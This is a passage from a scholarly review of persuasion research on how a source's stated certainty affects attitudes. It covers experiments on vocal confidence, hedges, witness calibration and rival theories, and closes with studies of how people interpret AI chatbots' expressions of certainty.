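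But the basic result has not replicated well. In the registered report *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the second experiment with 1,018 participants. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. The interaction between expertise and certainty was close to zero. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), although under the incongruity hypothesis it should make them less persuasive. It made non-experts more persuasive by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not significant.

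Across both kinds of source, certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. A randomly chosen reader of the certain recommendation would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the uncertain one about 55% of the time. Løhre and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the reason the source gave for being certain or uncertain, or on the reader's need for closure, meaning a preference for definite answers. Neither changed the effect as predicted.

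The replication did not repeat the experiment with weak arguments, so it does not directly contradict the claim that surprise leads to scrutiny, but it leaves much less for that claim to explain. The small overall benefit of certainty loosely supports the confidence heuristic, but a main effect like this fits the cue and argument roles equally well.

### Falling intonation and closer listening

In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested whether a speaker's vocal confidence can affect how much people think about a message, without relying on surprise. They proposed that a confident speaker seems more worth listening to, so people who have not yet decided how much attention to give will listen more closely.

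In the first experiment, 277 students at a Spanish university heard a man argue for a tax on junk food. To keep elaboration moderate, the researchers told them only that "some provinces in Spain are considering the legislation", which left it unclear whether the tax would affect them. The researchers edited 12 of the 22 sentences so that the pitch of the last word was 35 hertz higher or lower than normal. In the second experiment, 321 Canadian students heard a woman argue for a plan to let students work part-time in exchange for lower tuition fees. In the third, 447 British online workers heard an argument for the junk food tax, with the intonation changed in either 25% or 75% of the sentences.

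The table gives the argument-quality effects on a seven-point scale. The last column shows how much more confident the speaker seemed with falling than with rising intonation, also on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Argument-quality effect, falling intonation | Argument-quality effect, rising intonation | Difference in perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Spanish students | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
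| 2: Canadian students | 1.57 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 3: British workers, 75% of sentences | 0.69 | −0.07 | 1.13 |
| 3: British workers, 25% of sentences | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Falling intonation increased the effect of argument quality in the first three rows. In the second experiment, it raised attitudes by 0.38 points when the arguments were strong and lowered them by 0.47 when they were weak. A cue would have moved attitudes in the same direction in both cases. In the other experiments, the drop in attitudes with weak arguments was smaller and not statistically significant.

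Participants in the second experiment also listed their thoughts. With falling intonation, 76% of these thoughts were relevant to the message, compared with 67% for rising intonation, and favourable thoughts were more closely associated with favourable attitudes. Validation could explain the closer association, but it does not so easily explain the higher share of relevant thoughts, which suggests that participants were paying more attention.

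The last row of the table is a problem for this account. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that falling intonation affects scrutiny only if it is frequent enough. But falling intonation in 25% of sentences increased the speaker's perceived confidence by 0.66 points. That is more than in the second experiment, where it clearly affected scrutiny. If perceived confidence makes people listen more closely, it should have done so here too.

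Another problem is that the strong junk-food message attributed its facts to sources such as an Oxford professor and the Spanish Diabetes Association, while the weak one cited sources such as an unnamed college student. Listeners who caught only the sources might well have preferred the strong version without thinking about the reasons it gave. A larger argument-quality effect could then mean that people heard more of the message rather than examined it more closely. The experiment on tuition fees, which had the strongest results, used different messages.

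None of the three experiments was preregistered, and the evidence for the interactions in the first and third was only moderately strong (p = 0.042 and p = 0.023). A fourth, unpublished study did not find a significant interaction, although the effect remained significant when the researchers combined all four studies. Guyer's thesis also reports an intonation experiment at moderate elaboration that found no evidence for the proposed mechanism, but its design is so similar to the second 2024 experiment that the two reports may describe the same data. A preregistered replication would be more useful than more experiments that vary the voice.

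### Why fast speech is a poor measure of certainty

Fast talkers often sound confident, but speed can also make a message hard to follow. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, tried to separate these effects in six experiments with a total of 3,958 participants.

In the first experiment, 332 Canadian students heard the tuition plan at one of four speeds. They rated the speaker's confidence at 2.95 out of 7 at 113 words a minute, 4.70 at 148, 5.89 at 192 and 5.39 at 197. Argument quality mattered most at 148 words a minute, so students examined the message most closely at that speed and not at 192, where the speaker sounded most confident.

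Together, the six experiments showed the same kind of curve, with the most scrutiny at intermediate speeds, although the evidence was modest for the number of participants (p = 0.031). One preregistered experiment also showed a curve, but the researchers had predicted a straight line.

Participants' sense of how well they could follow the speaker statistically explained the curve, but their sense of the speaker's confidence did not. Very fast speech therefore seems to work much like distraction. This makes speed a poor substitute for stated certainty in experiments, including the 2019 detergent experiment, which varied speed and one other vocal feature.

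Participants also answered questions about their motivation, such as whether the speaker seemed worth listening to. In the pooled data, those who scored high distinguished less between strong and weak arguments than those who scored low (0.83 points compared with 1.12). Yet the intonation experiments are based on the assumption that people listen more closely to speakers who seem worth listening to. Participants answered these questions after hearing the message, so their answers may reflect how much they liked it. But some listeners may also have decided that they did not need to check what a speaker worth hearing said, much as people do with honest sources.

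### Hedges and "powerless" speech

Linguists and psychologists use the term "powerless speech" for a style that includes hedges, hesitations such as "um", and tag questions such as "isn't it?". Several experiments have varied both powerless speech and argument quality in the same design. In 1999, Thomas Holtgraves and Benjamin Lasky found that powerless speech made speakers less persuasive and gave a worse impression of them. Lawrence Hosman and colleagues added need for cognition to this design in 2002. In 2005, Kevin Blankenship and Holtgraves tested hedges, hesitations and tag questions separately, because a speaker who keeps saying "um" may seem nervous rather than doubtful.

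In 2008, Amanda Durik and colleagues argued that hedges are not always a handicap. In their experiments, a hedge's effect depended on what kind it was and whether it applied to the data or to the interpretation. Readers may reasonably expect a writer to know whether accidents fell by a fifth, but accept some doubt about why they fell.

The role of hedges is hard to identify even when an experiment includes strong and weak arguments, because a hedge can weaken a strong argument more than a weak one. Suppose that attitudes average 7 after a strong message and 4 after a weak one, and that adding hedges changes these averages to 6 and 4. The argument-quality effect has fallen from 3 points to 2, which could suggest that hedges reduced scrutiny. But people who read every version equally closely could produce the same averages, because "accidents may have fallen" is a worse reason for a roundabout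 than "accidents fell".

Hedges may weaken the arguments themselves, which researchers could check by pretesting the hedged arguments in the usual way. Changing the tone of voice largely avoids this problem. The intonation experiments therefore provide better evidence about scrutiny than experiments on hedges do, even though people read hedges far more often than they hear edited recordings.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

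In most of these experiments, participants could not find out whether the speaker's confidence was justified. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments in which college students could find out. An error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken statement.

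The Psychologist describes one of the experiments, in which two witnesses disagreed about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident and was relevant only because it showed how far each witness's confidence could be trusted.

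In two later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by that match instead.

A rough calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and half are blusterers. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they say they are certain, and blusterers are right 60% of the time. If a listener knows nothing else about a witness, a statement the witness claims to be certain of should be given a 78% chance of being true. If the witness then makes an error while claiming to be certain, the chance that the witness is careful falls from 50% to 11%, and the next statement made with certainty has only a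 64% chance of being true.

Now suppose the witness had made the same error tentatively, and that tentative statements are right 70% of the time from careful witnesses and 60% of the time from blusterers. The chance that this witness is careful falls only to 43%, and the next certain statement still has a 75% chance of being true. A confident error is therefore stronger evidence that a witness is a blusterer than a tentative one.

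Judging whether a witness's confidence matches their accuracy takes some effort, since listeners have to remember what each witness said, how sure they were and whether they were right. Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), which reports four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later study of preschoolers, describes the procedure. Each of two witnesses was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when right. Both then made further confident statements, and participants chose whom to believe.

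Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, while children and adults doing a second task at the same time chose the one who had always been confident. In the model's terms, the second task lowered adults' ability to think, and they treated confidence more like a cue than like evidence to evaluate.

This is the most persuasive demonstration that stated certainty can change roles in that way, but it differs from the usual persuasion experiment because participants decided which witness to believe instead of evaluating strong or weak arguments for a proposal. The second task may also have kept adults from remembering which statements each witness had been sure of, leaving them unable to use calibration even if they wanted to.

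The students in Price and Stone's experiment, by contrast, preferred an overconfident advisor. The two results are compatible. A witness who confidently makes a mistake has obviously been too confident, but a single wrong forecast doesn't show whether an advisor who said "80%" was overconfident. People may punish overconfidence mainly when a plain error reveals it.

In 2013, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun compared the confidence heuristic with checking an advisor's confidence against their accuracy. When participants learned how accurate their advisors were, confidence made accurate advisors more credible, but confident and inaccurate advisors received low ratings. When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested participants were in buying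 that information.

That last result means that a speaker's confidence can discourage people from checking whether it is justified. This does not strictly contradict the intonation experiments, because a listener could pay close attention to a confident speaker's arguments and still not look up the speaker's record. But it suggests that "more scrutiny" is too broad a prediction. Researchers need to specify whether they mean scrutiny of the arguments or of the speaker.

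### The evidence for each role

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues argue that research on vocal confidence provides some of the strongest evidence for the multiple-roles postulate, because vocal confidence seems to work through most of the roles. This is a fair claim for tone of voice, but there is less evidence for certainty expressed in words or numbers.

| Role | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
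| Cue | Guyer and colleagues on tone of voice when people are thinking little | Good for tone; plausible for words and numbers |
| Bias | The same experiments when people are thinking hard | Fairly good for tone, but without weak arguments as a check |
| Amount of thinking | Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues on falling intonation | Moderate for tone; the direction may differ for other forms |
| Argument | Tenney and colleagues on calibration, with and without a second task | Good for judging witnesses; largely untested for proposals |
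| Validation | No direct test of a speaker's stated certainty | Conjecture |

To argue that vocal confidence can validate thoughts people already have, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues rely on a 2023 study of vocal pitch by Guyer and colleagues. The study makes it more plausible that a confident sound can increase people's trust in their own thoughts. But it treated pitch as a feature of the recipient, the channel and the setting, so it doesn't establish that a speaker's certainty has this effect.

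As a direct test, researchers could adapt the painkiller experiments so that participants learn how sure the author was of the conclusion only after listing their thoughts. If the author's certainty validates those thoughts, it should produce the same reversal between strong and weak arguments that credibility did.

Even that result could have another explanation. An author who gives poor reasons for a conclusion but is very sure of it is plainly overconfident, and readers may think worse of the proposal because they think worse of its author. To separate this effect from validation, the experimenters could tell participants that the certainty rating came from someone else who had read the same arguments. The author's judgement would then no longer be in question, although readers might still doubt the rater's judgement.

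## Reviews, rival theories and the charge that the postulate cannot fail

Researchers can find a role to fit almost any result. Suppose an experiment compares an expert with a novice, and each gives a strong message to some readers and a weak one to others. If the expert is more persuasive with both messages, expertise was a cue or an argument. If the expert is more persuasive with the strong message but less persuasive with the weak one, expertise increased scrutiny or validated people's thoughts. The opposite pattern means expertise reduced scrutiny. If expertise makes no difference, readers were thinking hard and the arguments were too clear for expertise to bias their thoughts. If the expert is less persuasive with both messages, readers overcorrected.

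The multiple-roles postulate is open to this complaint because it is worded as a claim that a variable *can* work in several ways. No number of experiments in which the variable works in only one way could disprove that claim.

### Stiff's review and the reply

The best-known dispute began in 1986 with a review by James Stiff, a communication researcher at Michigan State University. Stiff thought the elaboration likelihood model underestimated people's ability to use arguments and source information together. Stiff instead proposed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's elastic capacity model, in which people have more attention available when a task demands more of it. Someone who starts to care about a topic could then take in more about both the speaker and the arguments, up to a limit.

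Stiff pooled the results of earlier experiments to test this. As involvement increased, the effect of the arguments on attitudes rose steadily, while the effect of source credibility rose to a point and then fell. The trade-off between cues and scrutiny, taken alone, predicts that the effect of credibility should only fall.

Petty, Kasmer, Haugtvedt and Cacioppo replied in 1987 that Stiff had misread the model. They argued that it does not restrict people to one kind of information, and that a variable with several roles could produce the curve. Stiff and Franklin Boster answered that year that a model this flexible could accommodate any result.

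Stiff's curve does not refute the model. At moderate involvement, a credible source may get people to read more closely, which makes good arguments more persuasive. If so, a credible source should reduce persuasion at moderate involvement when the arguments are weak. The curve cannot test this prediction because it describes credibility's overall effect. It also compares experiments that differed in much besides involvement, including topic and audience.

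Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014) raised the complaint again in *The elaboration likelihood model*, a review for marketing researchers. They questioned the model's descriptive character and asked for a better explanation of what moves people along the elaboration continuum.

### Results that would contradict the postulate

Defenders of the model reply that the circumstances determine a variable's role in advance. They argue that researchers should be able to predict the role from how much people are thinking, whether the variable bears on the merits of the position being argued, and when people learn of the variable. This reply works if researchers settle these matters before they see the results. The postulate then rules out quite a few possible results.

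| Conditions set in advance | Prediction | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Readers are heavily distracted and see a short, simple label naming an expert or a novice | The expert gains about equally with strong and weak messages | The expert gains with strong messages and loses with weak ones |
| Readers are attentive, the arguments are clearly strong or weak, and a pretest shows that the source's fame is irrelevant | Fame makes almost no difference | Fame matters as much as it does to distracted readers |
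| Attentive and distracted readers list their thoughts before learning who the source is | A credible source increases the argument-quality effect mainly among attentive readers | It increases the effect just as much among distracted readers |

One contrary result would not disprove the postulate, since the distraction might have been too mild or the fame might have been relevant after all. Its defenders can always make such excuses, as can defenders of most theories in psychology. The excuses become a problem only when nobody checks them. A researcher can check them by measuring distraction and relevance separately and deciding before the experiment what would count as a failed manipulation.

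Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers specify a variable's role before running an experiment, and the well-known experiments vary. Researchers designed the razor and answering-machine studies to look for particular roles, but they called attractiveness an argument only after seeing the shampoo results. In the fast-speech study, they predicted a straight line and explained the curve only after finding it. These explanations may well be right, but researchers cannot test them with the same results that prompted them.

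Outcomes are hardest to predict at moderate elaboration, where the model allows a source to increase or decrease scrutiny of the message and still act partly as a cue. The charge that the postulate cannot fail is therefore fair for much of the middle of the elaboration continuum but rather unfair at the ends.

### Cues and arguments as the same kind of evidence

Another criticism is that serving as a cue and serving as an argument are the same role. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson's *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999) proposed the unimodel, in which cues and arguments are both evidence and people draw conclusions from them in the same way.

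Kruglanski and Thompson see persuasion by cues and by arguments as one process, in which a general belief and a particular fact lead to a conclusion. They compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same drug. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, wants to ban freon from household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that harms the ozone layer should be banned, learns that freon harms it, and concludes that freon should be banned. Another believes that experts are right, learns that Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion. The elaboration likelihood model would usually place these listeners on different routes.

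Pieces of evidence still differ in how relevant they seem, how hard they are to process and when they arrive. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that earlier experiments confused these differences with the difference between cues and arguments. In all 13 prominent experiments they examined on the two dual-route theories, the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments. It came before the arguments in nine experiments and alongside them in the other four. Careless readers may therefore have relied on the professor's title because it was short and came first, whatever kind of information it was.

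To test this, they made the source information long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of David Whittaker, which described him as having worked either on university curricula or on physical education for young children. They then read Whittaker's letter in favour of a compulsory final-year exam, which contained four fairly weak arguments and two strong ones. The first experiment varied whether the exam might come to the students' own university. In the second and third, the exam concerned all of them, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third also included a version with a two-sentence résumé.

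The table shows how much more students favoured the exam when Whittaker was an expert on curricula, on a scale from −4 to 4.

| Experiment | Source information | Involved, undistracted students | Uninvolved or distracted students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One page | 1.17 | −0.53 |
| 2 | One page | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| 3 | One page | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| 3 | Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 |

When the résumé was a full page long, expertise helped only among students who had both the motivation and the attention to read it. Distraction did not significantly change the effect of expertise when the résumé was two sentences long. The results for the long résumé reverse the pattern of the original exam experiment, in which expertise mattered more to students with nothing at stake.

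Difficulty alone does not explain the negative numbers, though. If uninvolved or distracted students had simply failed to absorb the résumé, the expert should have had no advantage. Instead, the expert did somewhat worse in all three experiments. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two and may be due to chance.

A fourth experiment left the source's credentials out of the comparison. The 174 participants read two one-sentence arguments for the exam, then six longer ones, and each set was either strong or weak. When the exam was ten years away, attitudes were 1.27 points more favorable with strong short arguments than with weak ones, and 0.08 points more favorable with strong long arguments than with weak ones. When the exam could begin the next year, the differences were 0.20 for short arguments and 1.61 for long ones. The short arguments had the same pattern of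 effects as cues in earlier research.

In 1994 Petty offered several possible reasons why cues lose their influence when people think: the cue is less prominent in people's minds by the time they judge, the arguments outweigh it, people evaluate it less extremely because they think about it less, or they notice it and dismiss it as irrelevant. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that each of these could equally happen to a short argument at the start of a long message.

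Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model published replies in the same issue of *Psychological Inquiry*. Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer treated the dispute as one between "lumping" processes into a few and "splitting" them into many. They objected that the model had never equated cues with source information or arguments with the message. Duane Wegener and Heather Claypool argued that the unimodel was largely a new name for the elaboration continuum, which already covers differences in how much people process.

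The objection about definitions is correct. Petty and Cacioppo had accepted since 1986 that scenery could be an argument and that the number of arguments could be a cue. In their terms, students who study a résumé and then favour the exam have used expertise as an argument or let it bias their thoughts. Kruglanski and Thompson's own thought listings fit this reasonably well. With the short description, expertise affected attitudes through students' thoughts about the arguments in the letter, as in the answering-machine study. With the long one, it affected them through thoughts about the exam in general and arguments that students came up with themselves.

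But anyone who had used the original exam experiment to predict Kruglanski and Thompson's results would have got them backwards. To predict a variable's role, researchers must therefore consider how hard the variable itself is to take in, as well as elaboration, relevance and timing.

The unimodel still allows for the other roles. Kruglanski and Thompson accept that source information can motivate people to think more, and that evidence can bias how people interpret other evidence. They add that this bias should work in both directions, so someone impressed by an early argument will judge the author's résumé more favorably. They are less sure about persuasion that involves no inference, such as liking a proposal because of a pleasant association, and concede that it might limit their theory.

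A fair test of the remaining disagreement would match a source label and an argument for length, position and perceived relevance. If the unimodel is right, more thinking should change the influence of both in the same way, and the attitudes they produce should last equally long. A consistent difference would be good evidence for separate processes.

### Shortcuts that survive careful thought

The heuristic-systematic model also has two processes but relates them differently. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people prefer to save effort and think only until they are as confident as they want to be. A reader may start with a shortcut such as "experts know best", find that it leaves too much doubt, and then examine the arguments without giving up the shortcut.

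The two models therefore explain differently why careful readers still respond to a respected name. In the heuristic-systematic model, the name can act as a shortcut and add to the arguments' effect, unless the arguments contradict it. In the elaboration likelihood model, shortcuts should matter less as people think more, so if the name has a substantial effect on careful readers, this suggests that they weighed it as evidence or that it biased their thoughts.

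Chaiken and Ledgerwood overstate the contrast when they write that the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. Even Kruglanski and Thompson, who criticize the model, acknowledge that it allows the two routes to operate together.

The main evidence that careful readers also use shortcuts is that a source sometimes affects their attitudes without affecting the thoughts they list. Durairaj Maheswaran and Chaiken found this effect in 1991 when the cue and the arguments agreed, and the answering-machine study also found it. Chaiken and colleagues suggest that other experiments missed it because half of their groups received contradictory information, such as weak arguments from an expert. They recommend adding groups that receive no information about the source.

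However, the answering-machine study's index of careful thinking counted only thoughts about the product's features. If a participant wrote "this magazine tests things properly", they were treating the source as evidence, but the index would not have counted that thought, and the source's influence would have looked like a shortcut. The finding therefore cannot be used to choose between the two models. The finding that students trusted a poll of a thousand people more than a poll of ten is just as ambiguous. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the students as telling a reliable shortcut from an unreliable one, which is hard to distinguish from weighing evidence.

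Researchers could learn more by distracting people after they have read the message, as they form a judgement. People should still be able to use a practised shortcut while distracted, but they should be worse at weighing the name against the arguments.

In *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005) suggest that some people who examine the arguments carefully still use a shortcut. They conclude from the arguments that the author is an expert, and then agree because experts are usually right. The researchers gave 100 psychology students in Basel an article on course requirements. Strong arguments improved attitudes to its proposal and also made the author seem more expert. When the researchers controlled statistically for perceived expertise, the standardised effect of argument quality on attitudes fell from 0.54 to 0.38.

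By this estimate, about 30% of the argument-quality effect passed through judgements of the author. The true share could be lower, because students who liked the proposal may have rated its author generously. In two later studies, one about a vaccination for travellers to India, this indirect effect was stronger among people who considered themselves less expert. The argument-quality effect still shows that people read the arguments, but not that they judged the proposal on those arguments alone.

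### Source and message as evidence about each other

The same two-way influence is central to Bayesian accounts of persuasion, which use probability theory to work out how much someone should believe after hearing a claim. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two such models. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random.

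Let *h* be the listener's initial probability that the claim is true, and *r* the initial probability that the source is reliable. For a fair coin, the updated probabilities are:

*claim true = h(1 + r) / [h(1 + r) + (1 − h)(1 − r)]*

*source reliable = 2hr / (2hr + 1 − r)*

Suppose the listener initially puts the source's reliability, *r*, at 60%. If the source makes a claim that the listener thought 80% likely, the listener's estimate of the claim's probability rises to 94% and of the source's reliability to 71%. If the listener thought the claim only 10% likely, its estimated probability rises to 31%, but the source's estimated reliability drops to 23%.

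The other model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows a source to be less accurate than chance, so that its making a claim is a reason to disbelieve the claim. In the first experiment by Collins and colleagues, 99 people rated how convincing various claims were, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They rated each claim again after learning that it came from, say, a nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a replication with 79 people, reliable sources raised the ratings by 2.23 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73. Of the two models, only Olsson and Angere's predicts the decreases.

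Claims also affected how reliable people thought the sources were. Expected claims raised it by about half a point in two experiments. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points in one of them, but the result in the other was inconclusive. In a final experiment, 416 people rated a source's second, unrelated claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one.

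Collins and colleagues see a conflict with the elaboration likelihood model because their participants had no stake in these claims and should have been thinking little, yet combined source and content in a fairly sophisticated way. But a single sentence takes almost no effort to understand, and the experimenters asked people to rate exactly the qualities in question. People can elaborate despite low involvement when the task is this easy, which is close to Kruglanski and Thompson's point about short messages. A better challenge to the model would use long messages and distract the participants.

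The criticism has more force against the idea that a source adds a fixed amount to the arguments. In a Bayesian model, the value of evidence depends on who reports it, because a reader has little reason to believe impressive test results from an unreliable laboratory. In a 2009 study using an invented energy drink, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found that good arguments gained more than poor ones when they came from an independent consumer watchdog instead of a promotional email. Under the elaboration likelihood model, this pattern could suggest greater scrutiny or validation, but a reader who examined every version equally closely would also have good reason to respond this way.

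Bayesian accounts could explain some of the effects that researchers now attribute to separate roles. "Experts are usually right" and "this expert has seen the data" are both evidence, but they differ in strength. Some apparent bias is also reasonable, because a reader should consider who supplied an ambiguous figure when interpreting it. Similar reasoning could explain the reversal in the painkiller experiments.

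Probability theory does not replace the amount-of-thinking role. It specifies what readers should conclude from the facts they have noticed, but not whether a noisy room will stop them noticing. It has no obvious explanation for why keeping a page of thoughts in a pocket has an effect, or why a happy mood has opposite effects before and after a message. Nor does it explain why two equally favourable attitudes last for different lengths of time.

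Bayesian models can also be too flexible. A researcher who chooses the initial probabilities after seeing the results can explain a rise, a fall or no change. Collins and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring initial beliefs first. Defenders of the multiple-roles postulate should likewise measure elaboration first.

### What pooled studies can show

Pooling many experiments gives a more precise estimate of how much credibility matters, but usually gives little evidence of how it works. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 data sets with 4,502 participants. They included only research that measured attitudes at least twice after the message, which let them see how quickly the effect faded.

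Credible sources were at first more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. After an average of about two weeks, the difference was 0.21 to 0.23. The effect also depended on what people already thought and knew.

| Participants | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
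| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people without a prior attitude, credibility mattered significantly more to those who knew less, but knowledge made no significant difference among people who already had an attitude. This bears on a 1993 proposal by Mark Hamilton, John Hunter and Boster that cue effects occur only when people are forming an attitude, not when they are changing one. Petty and colleagues replied with an experiment in which credibility had affected people with prior attitudes. Kumkale and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether credibility matters more to such people when they are less able or motivated to think, and on their evidence it does not.

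Credibility's effect faded in every group, losing about half its size in the first row and between a third and two fifths in the others. The large, short-lived effect in the first row looks like a cue at work, but rapid fading distinguishes that group less clearly than the raw figures suggest. The comparisons are also between studies, and coders estimated participants' knowledge from the topic. The differences attributed to knowledge may therefore reflect other differences between, say, a message about a fictitious product and one about capital punishment.

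The larger difficulty is that a pooled average does not separate the roles. As in the roundabout example, a source that increases scrutiny may have no average effect. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026) pools effects on behaviour and has the same limitation, because people may buy a product after weighing an endorsement or after barely noticing it.

To learn about roles, reviewers would need to pool the interactions between source, argument quality and amount of thinking, preferably from the original data. They would also need to record when participants learned of the source and how much there was to read about it. Few experiments vary all of these, so such a review would probably have to wait for new experiments.

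## Studies of people who read or rate an AI's stated certainty

An AI system can give thousands of people the same answer with different levels of stated certainty, so it should be an ideal source for testing the multiple-roles postulate. Researchers have run many experiments on what happens when an AI hedges, but they designed most of them to find out how to stop people from accepting wrong answers.

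These studies rarely measure attitudes. *U-Lens* (2026) lists outcomes that an AI's expressions of doubt can change, including trust, agreement, perceived accuracy and task performance. Another common outcome is reliance, which means acting on the AI's answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates reliance from trust, which is an attitude towards the AI. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because they have no better one.

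The experiments also define an answer's quality by whether it is correct, whereas Petty and Cacioppo defined quality by what careful readers think. A wrong answer about a medicine can come with reasons that sound excellent to people without medical training, so they may read right and wrong answers with great care and still believe both equally. The difference in belief measures scrutiny only if readers can spot the errors.

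### What readers take an AI's certainty to mean

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated from 0 to 100 for how certain they sounded. A sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90, a plain statement with no marker of certainty averaged 78, and a sentence with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55.

These are single sentences about different facts, but they suggest that an unhedged answer already sounds fairly sure. Adding "I'm positive" raised the average by only 12 points, while the hedge lowered it by 23. So an experiment that compares hedged and plain answers is probably comparing low certainty with high certainty, not with a neutral midpoint.

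People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, others the share of the answer that was correct, and others the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. These interpretations could affect how people read, since someone who thinks that 85% of an answer is right has a reason to look for the faulty part, while someone who thinks the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right may not.

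One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Another said that a confidence rating would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Both comments describe the amount-of-thinking role, with high certainty discouraging scrutiny and low certainty encouraging it. Interview comments are weak evidence of how people actually behave.

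It is also unclear how much weight a careful reader should give to an AI's stated certainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that the phrases models use to express certainty do not reliably match the confidence measured from the models' internal workings. A reader who knows this has good reason to ignore the phrases, while someone who thinks just as hard but doesn't know it may count them as evidence.

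### Effects on belief and agreement

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Some saw a confidence label (high or low) or a confidence figure (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for the answer's sources, sometimes with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw none of these. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

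The confidence and source indicators had a small effect on the first ratings, but this effect disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

The researchers manipulated stated certainty, so they can conclude that it influenced the first ratings. They cannot tell whether people used it as a cue or as an argument, because they did not vary how hard people thought. Comparing medical and gardening advice is not a good substitute. Medical advice matters more, but participants were reading somebody else's conversation and had nothing at stake. The topics also differ in how easily a layperson can spot a mistake.

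The second ratings are a little surprising, because experiments on human witnesses found that confident errors damage credibility more than tentative ones, and the interviewees expected to react the same way to a chatbot. A penalty for confident mistakes could have cancelled out a bonus for confident right answers, leaving no overall effect. But participants saw only one answer, which is little evidence of how well a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy.

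Stated certainty had a stronger influence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025). Each participant saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The 122 people in the first experiment read the models' ordinary explanations. The 179 people in the second were told that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none.

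Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. They wanted to know how well each matched the facts. To measure this, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

*calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)*

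In an invented example, readers give half the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 60% chance. If 60% of the first half and 50% of the second are right, the gaps are 30 and 10 points, and the calibration error is their average, 20 points. With ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

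People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence, based on their internal probabilities, was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

In the second experiment, people believed "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least, with all three models. This effect looks stronger than the one Warren and colleagues found, perhaps partly because participants saw dozens of answers with varying certainty, which makes the differences hard to miss. Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants how likely the model was to be right, and a statement that the model is unsure is obviously relevant to that question.

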